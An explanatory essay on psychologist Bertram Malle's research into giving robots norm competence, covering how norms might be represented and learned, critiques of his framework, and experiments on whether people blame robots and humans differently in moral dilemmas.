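# Bertram Malle on what designing ethical AI requires

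## What does Malle think an ethical machine needs?

Bertram F. Malle is an Austrian-born psychologist who argues that machines acting among people need *norm competence*, the ability to represent, learn, activate, apply and update a community's norms. He studied philosophy, linguistics and psychology in Graz, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1995 and has been a professor at Brown University since 2008. He mostly studies how people infer intentions, explain behaviour and assign blame, and since about 2014 he has asked the same questions about robots.

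The proposal grew out of a project funded by the US Navy. In 2014, according to Naval Technology, the Office of Naval Research offered $7.5 million to researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown who wanted to build robots capable of moral reasoning. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the project with Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as co-leaders. Paul Bello, who oversaw the grant for the Navy according to Rensselaer, later became one of Malle's co-authors. Malle's laboratory was to work out how moral competence operates in people, help the computer scientists turn that into software, and test the resulting robots with human volunteers.

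### From human norms to machine norms

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), Malle, Bello and Scheutz start from the claim that no human community can exist without norms. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), a Robohub essay for general readers, Malle argued that people need norms to know what to do, what to expect of others and who does which job. Bands of nomads needed them to hunt together and share food, and farmers needed many more once there was land to own.

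Machines are now moving into communities of this kind. In the podcast interview *37. Social robots with Bertram Malle*, Byford and Malle (2019) discussed robots that check on hospital patients, help in classrooms and assist people at home. Each setting has its own detailed expectations about what happens next, and an interaction breaks down if someone keeps violating them. So a community of humans and machines will also need norms, and the machines will have to be able to follow them.

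That last step needs more support than the 2019 paper gives it, which is roughly that it "stands to reason". An iron that switches itself off prevents harm without representing any norm, so Malle needs to explain why robots can't all be built that way. In the Robohub essay, he argues that a robot cannot care for people or teach them using only responses written in advance, because human behaviour varies too much. The robot has to make its own decisions, and something has to guide them. This seems right, but it gives no reason to put a norm system into a machine without real discretion, such as the iron.

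Malle has also described this as a duty of designers. In 2014 Kevin Stacey interviewed him for Brown's news service and asked what he would say to people unnerved by the idea of moral robots. Malle said they should consider the alternative of a robot that looks after your ailing mother with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy, and that cannot make a hard decision about her pain medication. Keeping robots amoral, he said, "would simply be unethical". In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, Malle (2015) wrote a little more cautiously that deploying such a robot "may be" unethical.

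### What counts as a norm

Malle and his co-authors define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context. An instruction counts as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it (*prevalence*) and enough of them demand that others follow it (*normative demand*).

In their example, many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that the next customer do the same, so it is a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. A collective habit isn't a norm either, because nobody demands it, however common it is. A norm prescribes what to do in a particular setting, whereas a value, such as fairness or dignity, bears on many kinds of action in many settings.

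Malle and colleagues don't include punishment in their definition of a norm. They think a community could maintain a norm without ever having to sanction anyone. But to comply with a norm, an agent has to know that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other, and it has to act on the instruction *because* they do. A robot that stops behind the last customer because a body blocks its path is not queuing in this sense, even if it appears to be.

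The definition also doesn't require a norm to be good, so a cruel rule counts as one if enough people follow it and insist on it.

### The five elements of moral competence

Knowing the norms is only part of what Malle and Scheutz call *moral competence*. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they listed four components, treating norms and the language for discussing them as one. Later papers separate the two, for a total of five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Their chapter *Learning How to Behave* keeps all five but classes norms and vocabulary as constituents, and judgment, action and communication as activities.

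One of Malle's cases helps show what each element adds. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, but nobody can reach the supervising doctor to approve it.

Without a system of norms, the robot would have no reason to see a problem with filling a request for morphine from the drug cabinet. Malle doesn't list the norms at stake, but the obvious ones conflict here: staff should relieve pain, and nobody should hand out morphine without approval.

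Malle thinks an ethical machine needs a moral vocabulary. If a patient says that it is wrong to leave her like this, a robot that recognises "wrong" as a moral word has a simple and fairly reliable sign that this is more than a question about the medication schedule. Malle sorts moral words into those for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "thief") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). Because the full vocabulary is enormous, he suggests starting the robot off with prototypes, and he describes a study by John Voiklis and colleagues that shows how to find them. About 300 participants rated 28 verbs of moral criticism, each person on one of 12 properties, such as how intense the critic's emotion was. Two dimensions, the intensity of the criticism and whether the critic aims it at the offender, captured most of the differences between the verbs. A robot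 could learn a few typical verbs from each corner of this two-dimensional space and treat other words as approximations of them.

**Cognition and affect.** Suppose the robot discovers that the night shift skipped the patient's last dose. It has to recognize the violation and then do the harder task of working out how much blame anyone deserves. On Malle's account of blame, people look for the night nurse's reasons if she withheld the dose on purpose, but if she forgot, they ask whether she should and could have prevented the lapse. A robot would therefore need to reason about causes, infer intentions and consider what might have happened instead.

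Malle doubts that an ethical machine would also need feelings, because people can make moral judgments without much emotion, but he leaves the question to further research. But Malle and Scheutz (2015) point out in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that a robot that coldly announces how much blame someone deserves for hitting a child could upset the people around it. A robot may therefore need to show some concern for its moral judgments to be acceptable.

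**Decision and action.** Acting well is a separate skill from understanding the situation. Malle and Scheutz mention young children, who notice plenty of norm violations but still have trouble building norms into their own plans. The robot has to represent its options, weigh them under the norms and choose one, while staying open to new information. Malle and Scheutz think this requires the ability to learn from blame and choose differently next time, but not free will in any metaphysical sense.

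Malle's framework does not determine whether the patient should get the morphine. In the Stacey interview, he cites giving the drug as an example of the difficult decisions a care robot should be able to make. In the 2015 article, he calls the case a possible genuine dilemma but does not try to resolve it.

**Communication.** Whatever the robot does, the doctor will want to know why. If it acted on purpose, people expect a *justification*, a reason that shows the action was acceptable, such as that the pain was severe and no doctor answered. If a pump slipped and delivered a double dose, they expect a cause that excuses the robot's part in it. Moral communication also includes refusing improper orders and criticising other people's conduct. Malle expects some friction here because people will probably see robots as low in status, and those with low status are not always free to criticise.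 A robot nurse that correctly criticised the night shift might still breach a norm by speaking up.

### What kind of framework this is

With their five elements, Malle and Scheutz try to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, not to define "true" moral competence. They assume that people will expect at least some of the same capacities from robots. This approach avoids an older debate over whether a robot could be a moral *agent*, in which scholars had proposed criteria such as consciousness, free will and even a soul. Nobody has to decide whether a machine is fully moral, because it can have some elements and lack others, or have them to a degree, as children do. A robot for elderly care may also need a different mix from a security robot. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it appears to have norms plus at least one of the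 other four elements.

Put this way, the framework is partly a set of predictions about people, and experiments could show it to be wrong. The support for it is indirect, because Malle and Scheutz drew the list from existing work in psychology and philosophy rather than asking people what they want from a robot. People may also expect different things of a robot nurse than of a human one. Malle's own experiments on blame give some reason to think so, since participants judged humans and robots differently for the same choice.

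### Schmiljun's objection

André Schmiljun, of Humboldt University in Berlin, agrees that robots need moral competence but thinks Malle has described it badly. In *Robot Morality* (2017) he treats Malle as a functionalist, someone who defines a mental capacity by what it does, so that a machine could have it too. He compares the theory to a vending machine, with the five components as the coin and a morally competent robot as the can. He then raises a difficulty for each component. For example, he asks whose norms the robot would get and whether engineers would have to settle this country by country. He also asks how they could make sure that it uses moral words the way people do, when usage shifts with culture and history. He thinks Malle underrates emotion, and that a robot with all five components would have such a strong claim to be a person that we would have to accept it as one.

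Part of this rests on Schmiljun's claim that, for Malle, a robot is morally competent only if it meets all five criteria. Malle's texts don't support that reading well. Malle wrote in 2014 that a social robot should ideally have every component, but that is a goal for designers, and the 2015 article explicitly allows for robots with "some competences but not others". The question about personhood is fair, and Malle accepts that denying robots all moral standing may become unethical as their competence grows. But the question is mainly about how to treat such a robot, and it doesn't change what an engineer should build.

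In a later criticism, *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, Schmiljun (2019) quotes the line about having some competences but not others and objects to it. He argues that words like "element" and "component" suggest separate objects that a designer could swap or leave out at will. He prefers a theory by Georg Lind, who studies moral education, in which moral behaviour has two inseparable aspects. The affective aspect, *moral orientation*, consists of the principles a person prefers to act on. Following the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Lind sorts these into six types, ranging from avoiding injury to oneself to universal principles of justice. The cognitive aspect is the ability to apply those principles consistently as situations change. Lind calls this ability moral competence, using the term in a narrower sense than Malle does.

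Schmiljun's objection may well be correct as a point about human psychology, and Malle is closer to it than Schmiljun allows. Malle told Stacey that it would be "a grave mistake" to think of human moral competence as a single module, or to hope to build one into a robot, and that he expected a network of interacting processes. He and Scheutz also treat norms as a prerequisite for the other elements, so in their account a designer can't drop elements at random.

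For design, the objection is about integration. A robot could pass separate tests for spotting violations and explaining itself, and still behave badly when it has to do both at a bedside. This risk is real, but engineers have to build the language system and the action planner as separate software whichever theory of the moral self is right, so the sensible response is to test the whole robot among people. Malle planned for such tests from the start. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, makes repeated evaluation through community feedback part of the design method.

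Lind's theory gives engineers less guidance. Schmiljun concedes that Lind wrote about human beings, that applying his theory to robots could be difficult, and that nobody has yet explained how to turn moral orientations into algorithms. He also thinks the two accounts have enough parallels to be merged.

The highest orientations in Lind's scheme appeal to principles more general than any society's rules, so a person who holds them has grounds for rejecting what their community demands. Malle's list lacks such principles, although Schmiljun doesn't press the point. Malle's elements start from the norms that a community already follows and enforces. They would let a robot refuse an order that breaks those norms, but it is much less clear what they would let it do when the norms themselves are bad.

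## How could a machine represent and learn human norms?

A robot needs some way of storing a community's norms before it can follow them or refuse to. In 2019 Malle and colleagues could find no good model of how people store norms, so they described six properties of human norms and worked out what each would require of a machine. Norms come in several types, depend on context, and vary in prevalence and in normative demand. When norms conflict, people follow the one with the stronger demand. People also seem to keep norms in an organised structure rather than a loose list.

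### What the machine has to store

A norm can prescribe, prohibit or permit an action, and each type affects planning differently. A prescription gives the robot a goal, and the strength of the demand sets that goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal that the robot already has. A prohibition makes it drop a goal if the plan would involve a forbidden action or outcome. But a robot can't check every step of every plan against every prohibition, because the number of checks grows too quickly. Malle and colleagues suggest that it should plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current setting, which are few, and ask a person about any goal that isn't among them.

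This only works if norms are specific to particular settings. In the 2019 paper, 95% of the prescriptions that people named for everyday scenes applied to only one scene. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), a later and fuller report, gives a somewhat lower figure. The researchers showed 119 online participants four photographs each, from a pool of eight that included a library, a beach and a boardroom. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what they were supposed to do there, allowed to do there or not allowed to do there. The researchers took the ten most frequent answers of each type for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% appeared in only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions.

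In their second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene, seven that earlier participants had named for that scene and seven that they had named for other scenes. People accepted 95% of the prescriptions named for the scene, but also 51% of those named for other scenes. This means many norms that seemed unique to one scene also apply in others when people are asked about them directly. The researchers had also picked scenes that were quite different from each other. Norms will overlap much more for a robot that moves between a dining room and a lounge than for one that moves between a cave and a boardroom.

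Reaction times in the same experiment matter more for design. People recognised a scene's own prescriptions faster than those borrowed from other scenes (1,087 against 1,330 milliseconds), but prohibitions showed no such difference. The researchers think people recall what to do as soon as they encounter a scene, but recall a prohibition only when they consider the action. Some beaches, for example, need an explicit rule against nudity, but none needs one against murder. This supports having a robot plan from prescriptions. The risk is that its planner may consider actions that would never occur to a person, and that nobody will have thought to prohibit.

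To apply norms, the robot has to recognise its context, including the place, the time, the event and who is there in which role. It could identify the setting first and then load the relevant norms, or it could let single features, such as someone giving a speech, trigger norms directly. In 2019 Malle and his co-authors thought that machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context. That view is now dated because image-reading models have improved so much, but the robot still has to work out which norms apply to what it sees.

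To represent a norm's prevalence, the robot needs an estimate of how many people obey it. The designer would supply a starting value, and the robot would update it by watching people and asking them. Malle and colleagues report that the eight most common norms for a scene ranged in prevalence from 94% to 21%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how many participants mentioned each norm, not how many people follow it. The 2021 paper more accurately calls the measure "agreement".

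The difference can be large. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe very similar experiments, with samples of 100 and 360 people, and focus on permissions. Only 32% of participants thought of listing computer use as something the library permits. When the researchers asked directly about the library's seven most-listed actions, people accepted them 99% of the time. (The designs are so close that the 2017 and 2021 papers may share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.)

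Graded demand has better support. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) didn't include it among the four properties they proposed in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, and most formal models of norms leave it out. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle tested it in four studies by asking English speakers to rank or rate terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". In the last study, 190 people imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a new community, and rated from 1 to 11 how strongly each term conveyed the community's wishes. Prescriptions had five levels, from "suggested" (5.4) through "encouraged", "called for" and "expected" to "required" (10.3). Prohibitions also had five, from "frowned upon" (4.3) through "objectionable", "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden" (10.6).

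Participants agreed well on the order, and the publication list of Malle's laboratory at Brown University includes a replication in Turkish by Chi and Aydin. But participants rated the terms without applying them to particular actions. Malle doesn't know whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, or whether the steps between terms are equal. A robot could still estimate a norm's strength from such words, along with how consistently people comply and how harshly they react to violations.

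The idea that norms form a network has the least support. Malle and colleagues picture strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge, with links between norms that tend to come up in the same context. Their evidence is that people list widely shared norms slightly earlier than others (a correlation of −0.26). In 2021 they acknowledged having no direct evidence beyond this. They also pointed out that a norm network can't simply copy the associations in memory. For example, people closely associate tables with chairs, but the norms for them differ, since people should eat at tables and sit on chairs.

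### Writing a norm as a number

Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and D is the demand that connects them. They prefer this to the more obvious "if C, then D(A)" because the if-then of classical logic represents obligations poorly. For example, it makes "if this is a library, you must shout" true everywhere that isn't a library.

D runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). As invented examples, talking in a library might get 0.1 and returning a borrowed book 0.95. The authors cite a proposal to represent prevalence as uncertainty about D, using a confidence interval around the estimate.

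The scale can show whether a permission slightly encourages or discourages an action, but not how firmly a community protects that permission. In Malle's third study on norm terms, participants took "permitted" as slightly encouraging, "tolerated" as slightly discouraging and "discretionary" as about neutral. D can express these differences by moving a little above or below 0.5. But suppose that a care-home resident may refuse a bath and may also take the last biscuit. Staff should defend the right to refuse a bath much more firmly, yet both actions belong at 0.5 because the home neither encourages nor discourages either one. Raising D for refusal would mean that the home encourages residents to refuse baths.

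The interval doesn't work for prevalence either. Suppose a robot has watched 1,000 visitors arrive, and 600 of them signed the guest book. It has seen only three visitors reach the hand-washing station, and all three washed their hands. The robot has plenty of evidence about a custom that many people ignore, but very little about one that may be universal. If low prevalence and thin evidence both widen the interval, the two norms can have identical intervals. The robot should still treat them differently, because more observation would help with hand-washing but change little about the guest book. An ordinary confidence interval also narrows as observations accumulate, whatever share of people comply.

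Two years earlier, Sarathy and colleagues had used intervals differently, drawing on Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that lets some belief remain uncommitted. An interval of [0.9, 1] for "yelling is forbidden in a library" means that plentiful evidence supports the norm. The centre of the interval shows how much agreement there is that the norm holds, and the width shows how much evidence there is. This separates ignorance from disagreement but does not represent how strong the demand is.

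In their 2020 robot paper, Malle and colleagues gave each quantity its own place:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the type of norm with its force, and P is the prevalence. D_f and P can each have an uncertainty interval, which solves the guest-book problem. The authors suggest a scale from −1 to +1 for D_f, but this only rescales the old value D to 2D − 1, so permission is still a single point, now at zero.

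Olson and Forbus (2022), who are outside Malle's group, separate prevalence and demand even further. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, they built a system that extracts norms from English sentences and stores how acceptable an action is separately from how common it is, with either entry allowed to be blank. They object that Malle's definition requires people to both demand a norm and follow it, because cheating is common even though most people think it impermissible. Malle could reply that he only asks for a "sufficient number" of followers, and that most people don't cheat most of the time. Still, their approach seems safer for a robot. If half the staff in a hospital stop washing their hands, the robot should record that handwashing has become less common but continue to wash.

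### A conflict in a care home

Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. Malle and colleagues want the robot to choose the action whose violations are least serious in total, where a violation is more serious if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. They cite an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that works similarly, but they describe seriousness only in words. The simplest formula would multiply the norm's strength by the violation's duration.

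Suppose a care-home robot must be quiet at night but must raise the alarm when a resident falls. On the scale from 0 to 1, quiet has an invented demand of 0.8 and the alarm an invented demand of 1.0. Since 0.5 means no demand either way, their strengths are 0.3 and 0.5. At 3 a.m. a resident falls. If the robot sounds the alarm, it makes noise for two minutes, which gives a violation score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If it stays quiet, the resident lies there for 30 minutes until a nurse's next round, which gives a score of 0.5 × 30 = 15. These durations are also invented. The robot correctly sounds the alarm because that has the lower score.

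Suppose the alarm runs for 40 minutes once it starts, and the nurse is due in 20. The penalty for noise is 0.3 × 40 = 12 and the penalty for silence is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the robot stays silent and leaves the resident on the floor, which is clearly wrong. Duration matters when two norms are similarly important, but here it makes a nuisance count for more than an emergency because the nuisance lasts longer.

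A designer can't raise the demand for the alarm, because it is already at the top of the scale. With these numbers, rescuing someone can never count for more than 1.67 times as much as keeping quiet. The calculation also treats the steps on the scale as equal, though Malle's rating studies don't show whether they are. The designer could instead use a scale with no upper limit, or rule that no amount of noise outweighs a fall. The best solution may be a silent message to the night nurse's pager, which would break neither norm, but the robot can choose that only if someone has included it among the options.

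### Where the robot could find its norms

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for a norm into four kinds: instruction, behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way for a machine to learn norms. A nurse who says "you absolutely must be quiet after ten" conveys the action, the context and the strength of the norm in one sentence. A remark such as "everybody here is making a donation" also conveys how widely a norm is followed. But people rarely state their norms or put them on signs, and their instructions leave a lot out. The nurse hasn't said whether "quiet" covers squeaking wheels, or what to do when a resident asks a question.

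A robot can also watch what people do, as a newcomer to a cafeteria looks around to see whether customers clear their own trays. This is good evidence about prescriptions but poor evidence about prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. In a silent corridor at 3 a.m., the robot can't tell whether the home has a rule against noise or everyone is asleep. It also can't tell just from seeing a common behaviour whether people demand it of each other or only enjoy it. Uniformity is one clue that they demand it. People at an ice-cream stand queue in much the same way, but they eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways.

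The consequences of behaviour help to separate norms from desires. Everyone at the stand would rather be served at once, so waiting is a sacrifice, which a norm probably explains. Behaviour that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a robot has to infer what people want and what they gave up, and in 2019 the authors knew of no algorithm that could. The evidence can also mislead, since people make sacrifices for others out of affection.

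Disapproval is the clearest sign of a prohibition, and a sharper rebuke suggests a stronger norm. But a robot can observe disapproval only after someone breaks the norm, which seldom happens in the well-behaved communities where one would want to train it. Approval doesn't help much with learning prescriptions, because people rarely praise others for following them, for example by standing in line.

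Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone won't be enough for a robot to learn human norms, and that designers should give it a starting set to extend and correct.

### What researchers have built and tested

Sarathy and colleagues built a learning algorithm and gave it 30 participants' yes-or-no answers about what is allowed in a library and on a jogging path. Four of the six actions it learned about were the same for both places, including running, which it correctly learned is allowed on the path but not in the library. Its estimate for each action was an interval that began wide, narrowed with each participant and ended close to the actual share of yes answers. This is a modest result, because a simple average would have produced the same shares. The method should be most useful when answers are missing or some sources are unreliable, but in this test every participant counted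 equally. The algorithm also learned from survey answers rather than from watching people in a library.

The 2020 robot paper is a plan for a complete system. Researchers would first collect a community's norms through experiments like the ones above, training manuals and interviews. The robot would then play a "Norm Learning Game", first in text and later in virtual reality. Given a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, it would propose a series of actions, and people from the community would correct them. They could tell the robot that it had mistaken the context, that one action matters more than another, or that it had missed a norm, such as asking the chief physician before collecting pain medication. Because the robot can safely propose forbidden actions in the game, it would receive disapproval that is scarce in real life.

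When the robot weighs its options, the plan penalizes it for violating norms but doesn't reward it for complying, since otherwise it could collect endless rewards just for not crashing into things. The plan also treats efficiency as a norm, with a mild demand of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can compare saving time with being polite on a single scale. The plan had not yet been fully tested when it was published.

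Malle's group later turned to *behaviour trees*, a control structure common in robotics and video games. In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), Malle, Rosen and colleagues argue that these trees are a promising way to implement norms, but acknowledge that some challenges remain. In a typical tree, the program checks its branches in a fixed order and acts on the first one whose conditions hold. The care-home robot might first check whether a resident has fallen, then whether it is night, and only then make its deliveries.

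In his talk *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle described the trees as explicit, easy to update and "at least ordinal". An ordinal structure ranks norms but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The ranking would prevent the mistake with the 40-minute alarm, because the branch for falls always comes first. But a plain ranking can't represent cases where several weaker norms together might outweigh a stronger one, so it loses some of what graded demand was meant to provide. Malle also mentioned an ongoing project in which people teach the robot by adding actions and contexts to its tree or reordering its priorities.

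Any such system depends on ordinary people being competent teachers. To study whether they are, Vivienne Chi and Malle (2023) looked at how people choose between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done. They report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that the choice depended on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and the teacher's growing trust in it. This is encouraging because a robot needs instruction to learn new norms and evaluation to correct the ones it has.

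The later experiments are about trust. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) found that teaching a robot interactively itself causes people to trust it more, even when the robot learns imperfectly. Care home staff who have spent a week training a robot might therefore trust it more than its behaviour deserves. Two other results make this less worrying. According to Malle's talk, teachers' trust closely followed the robot's recent and cumulative performance and the difficulty of its tasks. In a 2025 paper, Chi and Malle found that the method of teaching shaped what people expected of the robot, but its performance determined how much they trusted it.

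## Do people hold machines to different norms, and what follows for design?

The methods described so far start from the norms that people apply to each other. A robot could learn these norms perfectly and still behave badly if people want something different from a robot than from a human in the same position. Malle and his colleagues have looked for such differences since 2015, mostly with stories about runaway trains. They first concluded that people apply different norms to robots, but later came to think that people apply mostly the same norms to robots and humans and blame them differently.

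### Norms and blame

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, distinguish moral judgments about norms from those about blame. People can judge what an agent should or may do before anything happens, but they blame an agent only after it has acted, and blame depends on much more than the norm.

They rely on the theory of blame that Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe published in 2014, which is also behind the earlier example of the night nurse and the skipped dose. In that theory, blame for an intentional violation depends on the agent's reasons, and blame for an unintentional one depends on whether the agent was obliged and able to prevent it.

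People can blame one agent more than another for breaking the same norm, so a difference in blame is not enough to show that they hold humans and robots to different norms.

Blaming a robot also assumes that it can weigh reasons and choose differently, which applying a norm to it does not. In earlier American studies, about a third of participants wouldn't blame a robot at all. They said, for example, that it had no moral compass or that its programmers were responsible.

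### The trolley experiments

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues report two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in moral philosophy, to a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch it to a side track, but it will kill one miner working there. Switching is the *utilitarian choice*, because it sacrifices one person to save four.

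In the first experiment, 73.5% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. In the second, participants learned what the agent had done. When the human switched the train, 49% of participants called it morally wrong, compared with 15% when he left it alone. The order was reversed for the robot, where 13% called switching wrong and 30% called leaving the train alone wrong. Blame also differed, and the researchers concluded that people apply "different moral norms" to humans and robots.

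The evidence about permissibility was weak from the start. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed it and found that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .36). They also mention replications by Scheutz and Malle in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

The difference in blame, or *human-robot asymmetry*, has held up longer, but it depends on how researchers tell the story. In an early draft of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so his death is a means of saving the others. Participants blamed the agent more for acting than for refraining (42 against 22 on a 0–100 scale), and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot. Scheutz and Malle suggested that people judge humans and robots alike when the killing is a means to an end. But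 their story also had the agent "direct the train toward the single miner", and later work showed that this phrase can remove the asymmetry even when the death is only a side effect.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle and Scheutz, reported three experiments with 633, 941 and 423 participants. The researchers added drawings to the story to show the agent as a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI. In the first and third experiments, people judged the mechanical robot differently from the human, but blamed the humanoid robot and the AI in much the same way as the human. The second experiment, the largest, did not replicate the asymmetry.

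The data barely support Malle and Scheutz's conclusion that a robot's appearance affects moral judgment. The two robots had identical descriptions, so the best test is to compare them directly. In the first experiment, that comparison wasn't significant (p = .11). In the third, the asymmetry for the drawing of a mechanical robot wasn't significant either (p = .08), and the asymmetry without drawings was significant only on a one-sided test.

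Komatsu and colleagues then compared Japan and the US. Their first experiment used the railway switch and had 503 Japanese participants. In the second, intervening meant opening a chute, which would stop the train but drop a miner to his death. They analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the US. In both experiments, people blamed humans and robots about equally for intervening but blamed robots more for refraining. The effect was small, and it wasn't significant in the American half of the second experiment on its own. It was much clearer among people who had said intervening was permissible and then learned the agent had refrained. They gave the robot about 17 points more blame than the human, and the gap was nearly the same in both countries.

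The average blame scores were as follows, rounded to whole numbers:

| Study | Human sacrifices one | Human refrains | Robot sacrifices one | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015, US | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, 2016, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Malle and Scheutz, 2016, third experiment, drawing of mechanical robot | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
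| Komatsu and colleagues, 2021, Japan, switch | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, 2021, Japan and US, chute | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In the 2021 rows, blame for the human and the robot differs only when they refrain. In the 2016 rows, it differs mostly when they act. Part of the reason is probably that the 2016 averages include people who refuse to blame robots, while the 2021 averages leave them out. Many of these people set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average whether it acted or refrained. In the first 2016 experiment, about 35% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. If all of them had answered zero, the other participants' average blame for the robot would have been about 37 for acting and 49 for refraining. The gap between the human and the robot would then be larger for refraining, as in 2021.

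### From different norms to different justifications

The main reason to reinterpret these results came from a military dilemma. In three survey studies, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, described an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot who could launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. More than 80% of participants said that the agent should launch, whichever agent they had read about. (This leaves out people who were uncomfortable making moral judgments about machines. Only 72% were comfortable judging the AI, and 51% the drone.)

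Participants still blamed the pilot and the AI differently. According to the summary in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), they blamed the pilot more for disobeying the order to launch than for obeying it, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying.

This is hard to explain if people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Launching risks harming one child to protect others, so we would expect people to blame the AI more than the pilot for cancelling.

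Malle and colleagues think that people more readily see humans than machines as part of a social structure that supplies justifications. A pilot's orders help to justify launching, and if he cancels, he is disobeying his commanders. People don't think of an AI as having the same place in the hierarchy, so its orders do less to justify launching or to make cancelling blameworthy. In the mine, people can imagine how hard it would be for the repairman to kill someone, and they blame him less for refraining. They don't seem to extend this understanding to the robot.

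In the 2021 book chapter that grew out of the early draft, Scheutz and Malle state the new view. They say people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each should decide, but accept justifications for the human's decision that they don't accept for the machine's, because they can't imagine the machine's experience.

The most recent paper is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, which Malle and six co-authors published in *Cognition* in 2025. In his talk on language models, Malle cited it together with the drone studies for the findings that 70% of people consider robots and AI viable targets of blame, and that people blame robots more than humans for inaction and less for deviating from authority. He suggested "mindblind" as an explanation for both differences, which fits the idea that observers have trouble imagining what a machine goes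 through. He also mentioned that people explain robots' behaviour with reasons, but prefer reasons about what the robot believed over what it wanted. For example, they might say that the robot thought the track was clear rather than that it wanted to save the miners.

This explanation covers both the mine and the missile strike, which the utilitarian one doesn't. But it is very flexible. When people imagine the human's position, they blame him less for refraining in one story and more in the other, and researchers could probably find an excuse or duty to fit almost any result. A better test would be to tell participants what the robot had considered before it decided, and see whether the gap in blame closes. Komatsu and colleagues recommended studying how a robot's own explanations affect blame.

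Malle's own data also contain an exception to the claim that the norms are the same. Japanese participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice the miner (65% to 55% with the switch, 51% to 40% with the chute). Americans made no such distinction in the chute experiment (55% and 57%). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a difference in Japan, on the theory that people with very stable social relationships are reluctant to let one human sacrifice another but wouldn't extend this reluctance to a robot. Their measures of how people perceive robots did not explain the result. For a designer who follows Malle's approach, whether the norms are the same may therefore depend on the community.

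### What other researchers found

Sundvall and colleagues point out that in the trolley stories, the utilitarian choice is always to act and the alternative is always to do nothing. People who criticise the robot for letting four miners die may therefore simply dislike its inaction, which makes people wonder why anyone gave it the job.

They therefore ran eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, using a rescue scenario in which doing nothing isn't an option. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat and everyone falls into the water. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the two who caused the accident or the one who didn't. Participants judged the robot more negatively for saving the two than for saving the one, even though saving the two saves more lives. They made no such distinction for the human. The pattern appeared again in a web survey of about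 19,000 people. It reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally culpable.

So people don't always want robots to save the greater number. Sundvall and colleagues think people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation, whether that is saving lives or protecting the innocent. The differences were largest when the agent violated a norm, as Malle's explanation would predict if people excuse a flustered human lifeguard more easily than a robot. But both choices are rescues, so the differences can't come only from people's tolerance of human inaction.

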